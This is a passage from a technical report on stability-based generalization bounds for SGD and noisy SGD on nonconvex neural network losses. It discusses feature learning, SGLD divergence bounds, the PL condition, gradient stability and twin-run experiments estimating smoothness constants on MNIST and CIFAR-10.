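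*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) proved the result in its title for shallow ReLU networks, and *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved the rate from 1/√n to 1/n. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) does study stability, but for the smallest-norm network that fits the data, which gradient descent approaches only in the limit of long training.

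### Whether the weights move enough to learn features

The same 1/√m scaling is used in the kernel regime, where a very wide network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) notes that hidden activations stay constant during training in the infinite-width limit, so the network learns no new features. The tanh example with 30,000 units is already close to this limit. If the starting loss is 0.69, the hidden units' weight vectors move a root-mean-square distance of at most 0.10, while their starting length is about 28 with standard Gaussian weights and 784 inputs, as for MNIST images.

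Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, quantify the link to kernels for deep networks with squared loss and a fixed output layer. With d inputs, the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of the corresponding kernel method is of order d(αT)⁴/m after full-batch training and d(αT)⁵/m + α after SGD. At large enough widths, the network therefore achieves the kernel method's optimal error rate, but this closeness also means the theorem can't explain why a network might do better than its kernel.

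Feature learning needs a smaller output scale and correspondingly larger steps. The mean-field scaling divides the output by m instead of √m. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how, when a network with this scaling learns from the outputs of a teacher network, its hidden units "move substantially and organize along the teacher directions". Richards and Rabbat saw the beginning of this effect on three tabular datasets. As they moved the scaling from 1/m^0.5 towards 1/m^0.65, first-layer weights that started at zero ended with larger norms. But existing convergence results for the mean-field scaling mostly lack explicit rates, according to *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025).

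Weak convexity does not rule out feature learning altogether. The following calculation, which is not a published theorem, uses the two-layer tanh network with logistic loss and replaces 1/√m with s/m. A choice of s = √m gives the kernel scaling, and a fixed s gives the mean-field scaling. No hidden unit can move further than r = sαT/m. The curvature is at least −0.77s/m and L² is s²/m, so for α ≤ 2/β,

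uniform stability ≤ (2.6s/n) (e^(0.77r) − 1)

The growth factor depends only on r, the furthest that a hidden unit could move. For s = 10 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.024 at r = 5 and 1.1 at r = 10, at any width. Units can therefore move far enough to change their activations completely while the bound stays useful. But the bound grows exponentially with r, and the calculation does not guarantee that the network fits the data before the bound becomes too large.

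Taheri and colleagues give an example where useful learning needs this kind of expansion. The label is the product of two of d inputs, each 1 or −1, and the network has one hidden layer with a quadratic activation. With a step size equal to the width, SGD reaches almost perfect test accuracy in about log d steps, and the number of examples it needs is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. Kernel-regime guarantees for this problem need about d² steps and d² examples. Each large step roughly doubles the part of the weights that detects the two relevant inputs. A shared step would also double any difference between twin runs in that direction, so a weak convexity argument with a growth factor near 1 can't cover it. Taheri and colleagues instead analyze SGD with fresh examples at every step and track the weights directly, without using stability.

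## Adding noise, assuming a favourable landscape or bounding gradients

The proofs in the previous section cover wide networks whose weights stay fairly close to their starting values. For general nonconvex losses, Ma and colleagues list three other ways to avoid step sizes of order 1/t: adding Gaussian noise to every update, assuming the PL condition, or bounding a gap between gradients instead of losses. Each option removes some constants from the standard proof and keeps others.

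### Comparing distributions instead of points

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with added noise:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − αₜ∇f(wₜ₋₁; z) + √(2ταₜ) ξₜ

Here ξₜ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian entries, and τ is the temperature. Most papers use the inverse temperature and call it β, but in this report β remains the smoothness constant.

*Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2017) explains the benefit of noise using a training run near a ridge between two valleys, as in Charles and Papailiopoulos's example. With enough noise, the run falls to either side at random, and replacing one training example only slightly changes the probability of each side.

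The proof therefore compares the distributions of the two trained models. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is v, the expected values of any loss between 0 and M differ by at most M·v. This bound doesn't depend on the slope of the test loss, so it also covers classification error, which jumps between 0 and 1.

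### What one noisy step contributes

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions P and Q is the average of ln(P/Q) under P. For two Gaussians with variance s² in every coordinate and centres a distance r apart, it equals r²/(2s²).

Consider full-batch training first, and suppose both runs are at the same point w. Their updates use the same gradients except for the differing example, which has weight 1/n. The centres of the next step's distributions are therefore at most 2αL/n apart, and the noise has variance 2τα. The divergence is at most

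(2αL/n)² / (4τα) = αL²/(τn²)

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between two whole training paths is the sum of such one-step terms, each computed from the same past. Both updates in a term therefore start from the same point, so the shared gradients cancel exactly and the smoothness constant β is no longer needed to bound how much they differ between two points. Contributions from earlier steps add up without being multiplied by 1 + αβ.

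Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), which gives

γ_stab ≤ (ML/n) √(Σₜ αₜ/(2τ))

Mou and colleagues track a related distance between the two distributions over time and obtain a bound of the same order. With L = M = 1, n = 50,000, τ = 0.0001 and 500,000 full-batch steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.1 for any β. The noise-free recursion with β = 10 exceeds 1 after 131 steps.

L now bounds only the updates, so we can clip each example's gradient to norm C and use C as L. The algorithm then sets every constant except M, and the proof holds for any network, including non-smooth ones such as ReLU networks.

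The added noise also moves the weights. In a direction where the loss is flat, the accumulated noise has standard deviation √(2τ Σₜ αₜ), and multiplying this by the stability bound gives ML Σₜ αₜ/n. This product is 0.1 in the example, so if the bound is 0.1, each weight in a flat direction drifts by about 1, whereas initial weights in a layer with 1,000 inputs are typically about 0.03.

### Noise with single-example steps

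Ordinary SGLD draws one example per step, so the two datasets lead to different updates only with probability 1/n, but when they do, the centres can be 2αL apart. Since KL divergence is convex, each step adds at most αL²/(τn) to the divergence, n times the full-batch value. The stability bound is then of order 1/√n.

Mou and colleagues recover the 1/n rate when the noise is large compared with a gradient step. The distribution after the step is then nearly the same whichever example SGLD draws, so a 1/n chance of drawing the example that differs between the two datasets changes the distribution by only order 1/n. The KL divergence is quadratic in this change, so it is of order 1/n². Their theorem requires αₜ ≤ 0.17τ/L², and each larger step at the start of training adds a term of order 1/n.

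Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, replace L in the result with gradients along the run. Let Gₜ be the expected average squared gradient norm over the training examples at step t. In the notation used here, their bound on the expected gap is

(4.06M/n) √(Σₜ αₜGₜ/τ)

The bound applies to batches of at most n/2 examples. It still needs a finite L because it requires αₜ ≤ τ/(100L²), which means the noise in each coordinate must be at least 14 times as large as the longest possible gradient step. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, the whole noise vector would be about 47,000 times as long as that step. Li and colleagues show that the condition can be relaxed to αₜ ≤ τ/L² if the constant in the bound rises from 4.06 to 42.2.

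With L = 1 and a constant step of 0.01, the original condition requires τ ≥ 1. At τ = 1, the bound after ten passes over 50,000 examples is at most 0.0057. Over those ten passes, however, the noise moves each weight by about 100 in directions where the loss is flat.

For full-batch training, Li and colleagues don't need to bound the gradients. For any bounded loss, the gap is at most (√2·M/n)√(Σₜ αₜGₜ/τ). Both versions also cover other outputs computed from the training path, such as averaged weights. But Gₜ is an average over datasets and runs, so a value from one run is only an estimate.

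Li and colleagues tested the full-batch bound on MNIST. As they randomised more labels in a set of 10,000 images, gradients stayed larger and both the bound and the actual gap grew. With 60,000 correctly labelled images the bound was non-vacuous, although they stopped training at 90% accuracy. They also report that larger noise made fitting random labels quite slow, which fits the earlier argument about random labels.

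### Bounds that stop growing with time

The bounds above grow with the square root of the total step size. Weight decay can stop this growth by pulling distant parameters back, so that the noise gradually erases the effect of earlier differences. For Langevin dynamics in continuous time with decay rate μ, Li and colleagues prove that the gap never exceeds

(2ML/n) · e^(4M/τ) / √(τμ)

Their theorem assumes that the unpenalised training loss is bounded by M and L-Lipschitz, and that the starting weights are Gaussian with variance τ/μ. It doesn't contain β.

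Because of the exponential, the bound is very sensitive to the temperature τ. With L = M = 1, μ = 0.0005 and n = 50,000, it is 0.098 at τ = 1 and above 10¹⁵ at τ = 0.1. But τ = 1 is too high for useful training. In the long run, the probability density of the weights is proportional to e^(−F/τ), where F is the penalised training loss. At τ = 1, weights with zero training loss are only 2.7 times as likely as weights of the same norm with a loss of 1.

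Li and colleagues also show that the gap eventually falls to 8M²/(τn), which is 0.016 at τ = 0.01. However, their proof guarantees this only after a time of order e^(4M/τ)/μ. At τ = 0.01 the exponential factor is e⁴⁰⁰, which makes this time far longer than any training run.

Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, prove bounds for discrete steps as well. They pair the twin runs differently, giving one run the mirror image of the other's noise along the line between them when both use the same examples. The distance between the runs then behaves like a random walk that tends to reach zero, after which the runs move together. Weight decay keeps them from drifting too far apart to meet.

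This argument brings β back into an exponential. For decay rates μ below β, the proof contains the factor

exp(2L²(β − μ)/(τμ²))

With L = 1, β = 10, τ = 1 and a decay rate of 1, the continuous-time bound levels off above 10¹² for 50,000 examples. Raising the decay rate to 10 lowers the bound to about 0.0001 but makes the penalised loss convex. With discrete steps, a gap of order 1/n also requires a step size of order 1/(n²d), where d is the number of parameters. For the ResNet-18 above, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

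Farghly and Rebeschini can drop the gradient bound if every example's loss is dissipative:

⟨∇f(w; z), w⟩ ≥ m‖w‖² − b

for some positive m and some b ≥ 0. Far from the origin, gradient steps then point back towards it. Steps of order 1/n give a gap of order 1/√n, with constants that are generally exponential in the number of parameters. (A remark in the paper recommends steps of order 1/√n, but for those the theorem gives only n^(−1/4).) Weight decay makes the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² dissipative, because ⟨∇f, w⟩ = 2ab(ab − 1) is never below −½. The theorem still doesn't apply, since it requires a global β.

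Later work relaxes parts of this:

- Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, allow noise that isn't Gaussian, as long as its variance is finite. They keep dissipativity and β, and they measure the gap with a separate Lipschitz loss. Without added noise, their nonconvex bound also stops growing with time, but it doesn't go to zero as n grows.
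- Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, obtain a rate of 1/√n without having to shrink the step size as n grows.
- *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) recovers the orders of Mou and colleagues' bounds without a Lipschitz loss, for a version of SGLD whose updates happen at random times.

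### A bound from the starting loss

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, remove the exponential dependence on 1/τ. They replace the comparison of twin runs with a measure of how far training moves the distribution of the weights from its starting distribution ν, which is fixed before seeing the data.

Let Pₜ be the distribution of the weights at time t, and let F be the unpenalised training loss. If weight decay matches the starting distribution ν, the stationary distribution of the dynamics is π = ν·e^(−F/τ)/Z, where Z is the normalising constant. The proof takes three steps.

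1. The same random update can't increase the divergence between two distributions, and it leaves π unchanged. So KL(Pₜ‖π) ≤ KL(ν‖π), and the right-hand side equals E_ν[F]/τ + ln Z.
2. By the definition of π, KL(Pₜ‖ν) = KL(Pₜ‖π) − E_Pₜ[F]/τ − ln Z.
3. Adding these gives KL(Pₜ‖ν) ≤ (E_ν[F] − E_Pₜ[F])/τ.

Training can therefore move the distribution only as far as the reduction in training loss allows. A standard PAC-Bayes theorem, which bounds the gap using the divergence from a fixed distribution, then gives

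gap ≤ √((F₀/τ + ln(1/p))/(2n))

with probability 1 − p over the dataset, for the gap averaged over the noise. F₀ is the average starting loss, and the function that measures the gap must lie between 0 and 1. The bound holds at any time and contains neither L nor β.

Harel and colleagues' bound is 0.19 for F₀ = 0.69, n = 50,000, τ = 0.0002 and p = 0.01. At this temperature, the factor e^(4M/τ) in Li and colleagues' bound would be e^20,000. On a few small binary classification datasets, including versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Harel and colleagues found temperatures at which their bound plus the training error was below 0.5.

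The theorem is for continuous time and a twice continuously differentiable loss, which excludes ReLU. The weights must also be confined to a box or decay at a rate of τ divided by the starting variance. For a starting variance of 1/1,000, this rate is 0.2, compared with the usual 0.0005, although Harel and colleagues saw little effect from the regularisation in their experiments. Discrete steps change the stationary distribution, and mini-batch noise makes it hard to find one explicitly. An acceptance test after each step could restore the stationary distribution but would again change the training procedure.

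The table compares the requirements. M is the largest loss, and μ is the decay rate.

| Result | Growth with training time | Temperature τ | Bounded gradients | Global β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, single examples | √(Σₜ αₜ) | At least 5.8αL² | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, mini-batches | At most √(Σₜ αₜ) | At least 100αL² | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues, full batch | At most √(Σₜ αₜ) | Any, but the bound grows as 1/√τ | Only on average along the run | No |
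| Li and colleagues, weight decay, continuous time | None | Of order M | Yes | No |
| Farghly and Rebeschini, weight decay | None | Of order L²β/μ² | Yes | Yes |
| Farghly and Rebeschini, dissipative loss | None | High, since constants are exponential in 1/τ | No | Yes |
| Harel and colleagues, continuous time | None | Of order 1/n | No | No |

### How the PL condition limits instability

The PL condition keeps plain SGD and assumes a favourable loss surface instead. A training loss F satisfies it with constant μ if

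½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − min F)

From here on, μ denotes this constant, not a decay rate. The condition allows a nonconvex loss to have many global minima but no saddle points.

Let F and F′ be the training losses on twin datasets, with minimisers w and w′. Since the gradient of F′ at w′ is zero, the gradient of F there comes only from the differing example and has norm at most 2L/n. By the PL condition, F(w′) is at most 2L²/(μn²) above the minimum of F. The PL condition also implies quadratic growth:

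F(w) − min F ≥ (μ/2) × (distance from w to the nearest minimiser)²

So w′ is within 2L/(μn) of some minimiser of F, and the losses at these two points differ by at most 2L²/(μn) on any example. For L = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the bound on the loss difference is 0.0004, the same as the earlier strongly convex bound.

Charles and Papailiopoulos extend this argument to any algorithm that approaches a global minimum, with no condition on its step sizes. If training stops when the loss is ε above its minimum, their bound gains a term of order L√(ε/μ). Ignoring constants, ε must be below about 10⁻⁸ to keep that term under 0.0004 in the example.

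The minimiser of F nearest to w′ may not be the one that training on F would find. Charles and Papailiopoulos's theorem on uniform stability assumes that the two are the same, an assumption they call "extremely strict". It fails for most networks, whose minima form continuous sets.

The expected gap doesn't need this assumption. By the symmetry argument in the first section, f(w′; zᵢ) − f(w; zᵢ) and f(w; zᵢ′) − f(w′; zᵢ′) both average to the expected gap. Their sum is

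n(F(w′) − F(w)) + n(F′(w) − F′(w′))

because all the shared examples cancel. The PL condition bounds each bracket by 2L²/(μn²), so the expected gap is at most 2L²/(μn), whichever minimisers training selects. Charles and Papailiopoulos prove a similar bound for the pointwise hypothesis stability of the first section.

They also cover losses that satisfy quadratic growth but not the PL condition. If every training set can be fitted with zero loss, a model retrained without one example has an average loss of at most M/n on the full training set. By quadratic growth, it is then within a distance of order √(M/(μn)) of a minimiser of that average loss. The stability bound is 2L√(M/(μn)), or 0.028 with the numbers above and M = 1.

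### When networks satisfy the condition

A Lipschitz bound with constant L and quadratic growth with constant μ can't both hold over the whole parameter space. The Lipschitz bound means F exceeds its minimum by at most L times the distance to the nearest minimiser, while quadratic growth means it exceeds it by at least μ/2 times the squared distance. Both can hold only within a distance of 2L/μ of the minimisers, so a proof still has to show that the runs stay in that region.

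Charles and Papailiopoulos show that deep linear networks satisfy the PL condition almost everywhere, but μ depends on the weights. The two-weight loss f = ½(ab − 1)² shows how:

½‖∇f‖² = (a² + b²)·f

The usable constant μ is the smallest value of a² + b² in the region. It is zero if the region contains the origin, which is a saddle point. If the labels are between −1 and 1 and both runs stay where 1 ≤ a² + b² ≤ 4, then μ = 1 and L = 6. For 50,000 examples, the bound on the expected gap is then 0.0014, while the true gap of a fully trained model is at most 0.00002.

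For a network that can fit any labels, μ can shrink so fast that the bound is useless. Take squared loss and a wide network close to its linear approximation. Let r be the vector of its n prediction errors, and let K be the matrix of inner products between the output gradients ∇Φ at the training inputs. Then

F = ‖r‖²/(2n) and ‖∇F‖² = rᵀKr/n²

If r can point in any direction, the best μ is the smallest eigenvalue of K divided by n. Suppose the output gradients have norm at most g and the errors are at most u. The n eigenvalues add up to at most ng², so the smallest is at most g² and μ is at most g²/n. The loss has Lipschitz constant L = ug, so 2L²/(μn) is at least 2u², which is four times the largest possible loss, u²/2, however many examples there are. The random-label objection applies here too, because a single μ has to work for every dataset.

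### Comparing gradients instead of losses

Finding a global minimum of a nonconvex loss is generally infeasible, so optimisation theory usually proves only that the gradient of the training loss becomes small. In 2023 Lei introduced a matching notion of stability. A procedure A is ε-gradient stable if, for all twin datasets S and S′ and every example z,

E‖∇f(A(S); z) − ∇f(A(S′); z)‖² ≤ ε²

Let R be the expected loss and F the training loss on S. Chen and colleagues restate Lei's theorem as

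E‖∇R(A(S)) − ∇F(A(S))‖ ≤ 4ε + σ/√n

where σ² bounds the variance of the gradient across examples. The term σ/√n is sampling error. The expected gap between losses has no such term because positive and negative errors cancel, whereas norms of gradient errors can't.

The proof replaces each training example in turn with a fresh one. Switching to the model trained on the modified data and back adds 2ε to the bound in total. The rest is an average of n terms, and in each, a model is evaluated on an example it wasn't trained on. These terms have mean zero and are nearly uncorrelated, so their average has norm at most σ/√n + 2ε.

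Adding the training gradient to the bound on the gradient gap gives a bound on the gradient of the expected loss. The gap bound doesn't contain L, but it depends on σ, and a proof normally uses a global β to turn the distance between twin runs into ε. For the two-weight loss with varying labels, neither σ nor β is finite over the whole space, since the spread of the gradients grows with the weights.

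Gradient stability also doesn't slow the separation of twin runs. For SGD clipped at norm C, Chen and colleagues combine burn-in with the fact that the runs are never more than 2C Σₜ αₜ apart. This gives

ε ≤ 2βC √(T/n) Σₜ αₜ

With C = 1, β = 10, a constant step of 0.01 and 50,000 examples, 4ε exceeds 1 after 43 steps. Ma and colleagues point out that results for gradients typically don't extend to several passes over the data. The best tradeoff in Chen and colleagues' analysis takes about n^(1/3) steps, or 37 steps for 50,000 examples if the constant is 1. With finite gradient variance, the resulting bound on the gradient of the expected loss is of order n^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data.

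### Heavy tails and kinks

Gradient noise in neural network training can have such heavy tails that a finite variance is a doubtful assumption. Chen and colleagues assume only that, for some r between 1 and 2,

E‖∇f(w; z) − ∇R(w)‖^r ≤ σ^r

at every w. They split the noise at a threshold. The part below it has finite variance, so Lei's argument applies, and the moment condition limits the average size of the part above it. The best threshold turns the sampling term into a constant between 1 and 3 times σ·n^(−(r−1)/r). For 50,000 examples, the sampling term is 0.0045σ at r = 2 and about 0.065σ at r = 1.5.

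This theorem concerns the gradient gap of any gradient-stable procedure. Chen and colleagues apply it to clipped SGD and to normalised SGD, which rescales every mini-batch gradient to length 1 and so has no threshold to tune.

An October 2026 version of the paper adds losses with kinks. For these losses, it replaces the goal of a small gradient with Goldstein stationarity, which requires some weighted average of the gradients within a small radius to be close to zero. The change is needed because the gradient of |w| has magnitude 1 however close w is to the minimum. At w = 0.001, though, a radius of 0.01 includes points with gradients of −1 and 1, so their weighted average can be zero.

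Chen and colleagues bound this quantity using the gradient stability of a smoothed version of the loss. They assume neither a global β nor weak convexity. Lei's result for nonsmooth losses relies on weak convexity, which fails at downward kinks such as the one in −|w|. Chen and colleagues still need the Lipschitz constants of the individual losses to have a finite r-th moment. They apply their result to a family of methods called online-to-nonconvex conversion, not to ordinary SGD.

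### From small gradients to small losses

The expected loss can be large even where its gradient is small. At a = b = 0, the two-weight loss has zero gradient on every example, so the training and expected gradients are both zero, but the loss is ½ when the label is 1. The gradient is also zero at poor local minima.

A bound on the gradient gap can still bound the loss gap if it holds along the whole line from w₀ to the trained model. The expected loss gap at w₀ is zero, because w₀ doesn't depend on the data. If the expected gradient gap is at most g at every fixed fraction of the way along the line, and the trained model is never further than D from w₀, its expected loss gap is at most gD. Sampling error alone contributes σD/√n to this bound, or 0.006 for σ = 1, D = 1.37 and n = 50,000 examples, so the bound shrinks at best at a rate of 1/√n.

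Low expected loss follows if the expected loss R itself satisfies the PL condition:

R(w) − min R ≤ ‖∇R(w)‖²/(2μ)

Because the gradient is squared, a gradient of order 1/√n gives an excess loss of order 1/n, and a gradient of order log(n)/n gives log²(n)/n². *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the excess loss can achieve the log²(n)/n² rate under the PL condition, smoothness and a Lipschitz loss. Previous high-probability stability bounds for strongly convex problems reached log(n)/n at best.

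This rate can't hold for every problem that meets those three conditions. The earlier problem of estimating a mean from numbers between 0 and 1 meets all three, with L = β = μ = 1 if w also stays between 0 and 1. Its expected excess loss is exactly σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the numbers. A rate near 1/n² is possible there only if σ² shrinks roughly like 1/n, which means the best model has almost no loss.

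## Computing the bound for a real run and testing it

Someone with a training run can estimate L and β, insert them into Theorem 3.12 and compare the result with measurements from twin runs. The comparison can show that the bound is useless or that an estimate of L or β is too low, but it can't prove a bound, because constants measured along one run are not upper limits.

### Estimating gradient norms and curvature

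L bounds the gradient norm of every example, so the norm of a mini-batch's average gradient can underestimate it. If one example in a batch of 100 has a gradient norm of 100 and the others have zero gradients, the average gradient has norm 1. Averaging can also hide curvature, since positive and negative curvatures on different examples can cancel.

Power iteration estimates the top curvature by repeatedly multiplying a unit vector v by the Hessian H and rescaling it to length 1. Because Hv is the gradient of ⟨∇f(w), v⟩ with v held fixed, each round takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

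The norm ‖Hv‖ approaches the largest absolute curvature from below, so stopping early underestimates it. For the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² at a = b = 2, the curvatures are 11 and −3. Starting from v = (1, 0), the first three rounds give 8.06, 10.64 and 10.97.

Weak convexity bounds depend on the most negative curvature instead. A second power iteration on H − λI finds it, where λ is the largest absolute curvature and I is the identity matrix. In the example, H − 11I has eigenvalues 0 and −14, so the iteration returns −14, and adding 11 gives −3.

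These measurements have to span all of training and include held-out examples. With twin runs, they also have to include points on the line between the two parameter vectors.

### The numbers for a small MNIST network

Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated the constants for a convolutional network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST. The network has three convolutional layers interleaved with max-pooling, followed by a fully connected layer with 16 units. The largest gradient and Hessian norms during training gave L = 78.72 and β = 1,692.28. They also estimated ρ, the limit on how fast the curvature changes, at 3,823.73 and set c to 0.001.

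For illustration, take one pass over 60,000 images and a loss between 0 and 1, so T = n = 60,000 and M = 1. Then q = βc = 1.692 and 2cL² = 12.39, and Theorem 3.12 gives

(1 + 1/1.692) · 12.39^0.371 · 60,000^0.629 / 60,000 ≈ 0.068

A schedule with steps ten times larger gives a much weaker bound:

| Quantity | c = 0.001 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent q | 1.69 | 16.9 |
| Best burn-in cutoff | 2,570 steps | 42,500 steps |
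| Bound on uniform stability | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| Sum of all step sizes | 0.0116 | 0.116 |
| Furthest the parameters can move | 0.91 | 9.1 |

The schedule that gives the bound of 0.068 allows very little training. Its step sizes add up to about 0.012, the same as twelve steps of 0.001. If the parameters moved the full 0.91 and all 18,000 weights shared the movement equally, each would change by 0.007. Half of the total step size falls within the first 184 steps. To match the total step size of one pass at a constant 0.001, c would have to be about 5.2, and the bound would then be 1, the same as the trivial bound T/n.

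The estimates also can't both be global constants of a loss between 0 and 1. By the self-bounding property, a non-negative loss with a global β of 1,692.28 can have a gradient norm of 78.72 only where the loss is at least 78.72²/(2 × 1,692.28) = 1.83. If the loss can reach 1.83, the first bound rises from 0.068 to 0.10. If the loss stays below 1, β must be at least 3,098, and the bound rises to 0.17. Max-pooling also creates kinks in the loss, so no finite β can hold globally.

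In this experiment, Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound was about ten times smaller than Hardt and colleagues' bound. With the numbers above and an expected loss of 1, γ, their measure of curvature near the starting point, would have to be about 330, or a fifth of β, to give a tenfold reduction. They also computed the bound for seven pretrained starting points, taken every 200 steps, and it became smaller still. They suspect this came from the falling validation error, which they used to estimate the expected loss in the formula. But c = 0.001 is far above the limit in their theorem, so the comparison does not show that their guarantee is tighter.

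### Training the twin runs

A twin-run experiment measures the distance that the stability proof tries to bound. The following procedure extends the design that Hardt and colleagues used:

1. Train twice on the same dataset with the same seed. The distance δₜ should stay exactly zero. If it doesn't, the hardware or software is adding noise that would contaminate the experiment.
2. Remove a random example from the data and call the rest S. Create S′ by replacing a random example in S with the removed one.
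3. Train on S and S′ with the same starting weights, batch order, data augmentation and dropout masks.
4. Record δₜ for each layer and for the whole network at regular intervals, together with the training and test losses.
5. On batches that both runs share, also record δₜ/δₜ₋₁ and the difference between the runs' gradients divided by δₜ₋₁. The first ratio is the actual growth per step. The second is a lower limit on any valid β.
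6. Repeat with other replacements and seeds, and include runs that draw the differing example late.

The average distance at the end can't be compared directly with Theorem 3.12, because the theorem bounds the distance only for runs that first draw the differing example after burn-in. Those runs contribute at most (2L/(βn))(T/t₀)^q to the average. In the MNIST example with c = 0.001, this limit is 0.00032 for runs whose first draw comes after step 2,570. A reliably larger measured contribution would show that L or β is too small, but a smaller one wouldn't show that either constant is large enough.

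We can also use the final models to check the generalisation gap. For each differing example, we can subtract its loss on the model that trained on it from its loss on the model that didn't. By the identity in the first section, this difference averages to the expected gap. The usual difference between test and training loss is a less noisy estimate. With 10,000 test examples and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the loss, the test loss has a standard error of 0.003, which is small enough to test a bound of 0.068.

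A few dozen random replacements estimate average behaviour, but are unlikely to include the worst pair of datasets.

### What the original experiments found

Hardt and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST, a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, AlexNet on ImageNet, and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on the Penn Treebank text collection. They recorded the distance between corresponding layers every 100 updates and the training and test errors once per pass through the training data.

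The CIFAR-10 experiment is the easiest to interpret because it used constant step sizes without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. The network still reached a test error below 20%. AlexNet didn't perform reasonably well without regularisation and augmentation, so the main AlexNet experiments include both.

The distance between twin runs grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It also tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. Hardt and colleagues didn't report L or β for these networks, so the experiments compare the shapes of the curves and not the values of the bounds.

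Halving the step size roughly halved the gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. This resembles the convex bound, which is proportional to the sum of the step sizes. The nonconvex bound for constant step sizes behaves very differently. With L = 1, β = 10 and n = 50,000, it exceeds 1 at step 131 for a step size of 0.01, and halving the step size only delays this to step 255.

The twin runs also moved apart considerably faster when Hardt and colleagues placed the differing example at the start of every pass than when they placed it at the end. The effect was strongest on ImageNet. This result supports the burn-in argument.

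On MNIST, replacing cross-entropy with squared error somewhat reduced both the gap and the distance. On ImageNet, changing the model's size affected the gap much less than changing the step size did.

### Newer measurements of diverging runs

In convex problems, where both constants can exist globally, measured distances agree with the theory. *Learning Theory of the SVRG* (2026) studies SVRG and SAGA, two variants of SGD that reduce gradient noise by reusing earlier gradients. For logistic regression on a mushroom dataset, the theoretical bound stayed above the measured distance throughout training. On MNIST, the distance grew with the number of passes and the step size, much as it did for SGD.

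*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* reports similar measurements on eight standard datasets, converted to binary classification where necessary. For both Polyak's and Nesterov's momentum, the distance increased with the step size and the momentum parameter.

Deep networks behave less simply. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, slightly changed one copy's weights, and trained both with the same batches and other random choices. This isolates how much the shared updates spread the copies apart, although the initial difference is in the weights rather than in a training example.

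For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training sent the two copies to different minima. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through. By the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial weight scale had a clear effect.

The short unstable phase may outlast burn-in. In a run of 100 passes, the first 0.5% of training is half a pass, so with shuffled data SGD has a 50% chance of drawing the differing example before that phase ends. The MNIST schedule above avoids this only by making its later steps tiny.

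Kwok and colleagues found that distance did not grow exponentially over training as a whole. They also measured the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which training loss on the line between the two final models exceeds the value interpolated from their losses. A positive barrier means a ridge separates the models. Distance and barrier were strongly related in the vision experiments but had little or no relation in fine-tuned language models. Parameter distance is therefore an unreliable substitute for the change in loss, especially since two models in different valleys can perform equally well.

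Some training choices had effects that the worst-case formulas wouldn't predict:

- Weight decay reduced stability, although it lowers the theoretical growth factor. Kwok and colleagues suspect that it leads training into regions of higher curvature.
- A wider, shallower network was more stable, as were longer warm-up and larger batches. But combining the wider network with longer warm-up didn't remove the instability at the start.
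- Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, but further pretraining didn't always help. On two language tasks, a BERT model pretrained for 2 million steps was less stable during fine-tuning than earlier checkpoints. The language model OLMo, fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also became less stable with longer pretraining.

### Why measured curvature can give a factor of 3

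Using a measured curvature for β also has a problem that smaller steps may not solve. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the top curvature of the training loss often rises during full-batch training until it settles near 2/α, where α is the step size. This regime is called the edge of stability because, on a quadratic loss, steps overshoot by a growing amount in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/α.

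With β = 2/α, the worst-case growth factor 1 + αβ equals 3. For L = 1, n = 50,000 and a step size of α = 0.01, the constant-step bound exceeds 1 after 15 steps. Reducing α to 0.0001 delays this by only four steps, to 19, if the curvature again rises to 2/α.

The factor of 3 is far too pessimistic because, as in the weak convexity argument, only negative curvature pushes twin runs apart as long as no curvature exceeds 2/α. At exactly 2/α, a gradient step reverses a small difference between the runs without making it longer. If α = 0.01 and all curvatures between the twin runs lie between −5 and 200, a full-batch step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1.05. Over 100 steps, the distance can grow by a factor of at most 131, compared with 5 × 10⁴⁷ if each step could triple it.

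For SGD, the full-batch curvature is generally too small to use as β. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that what they call batch sharpness settles at 2/α. Batch sharpness is the expected curvature of a mini-batch's loss in the direction of that mini-batch's gradient. The top curvature of the full training loss usually stays lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation for this difference, which the 2024 paper had left open.

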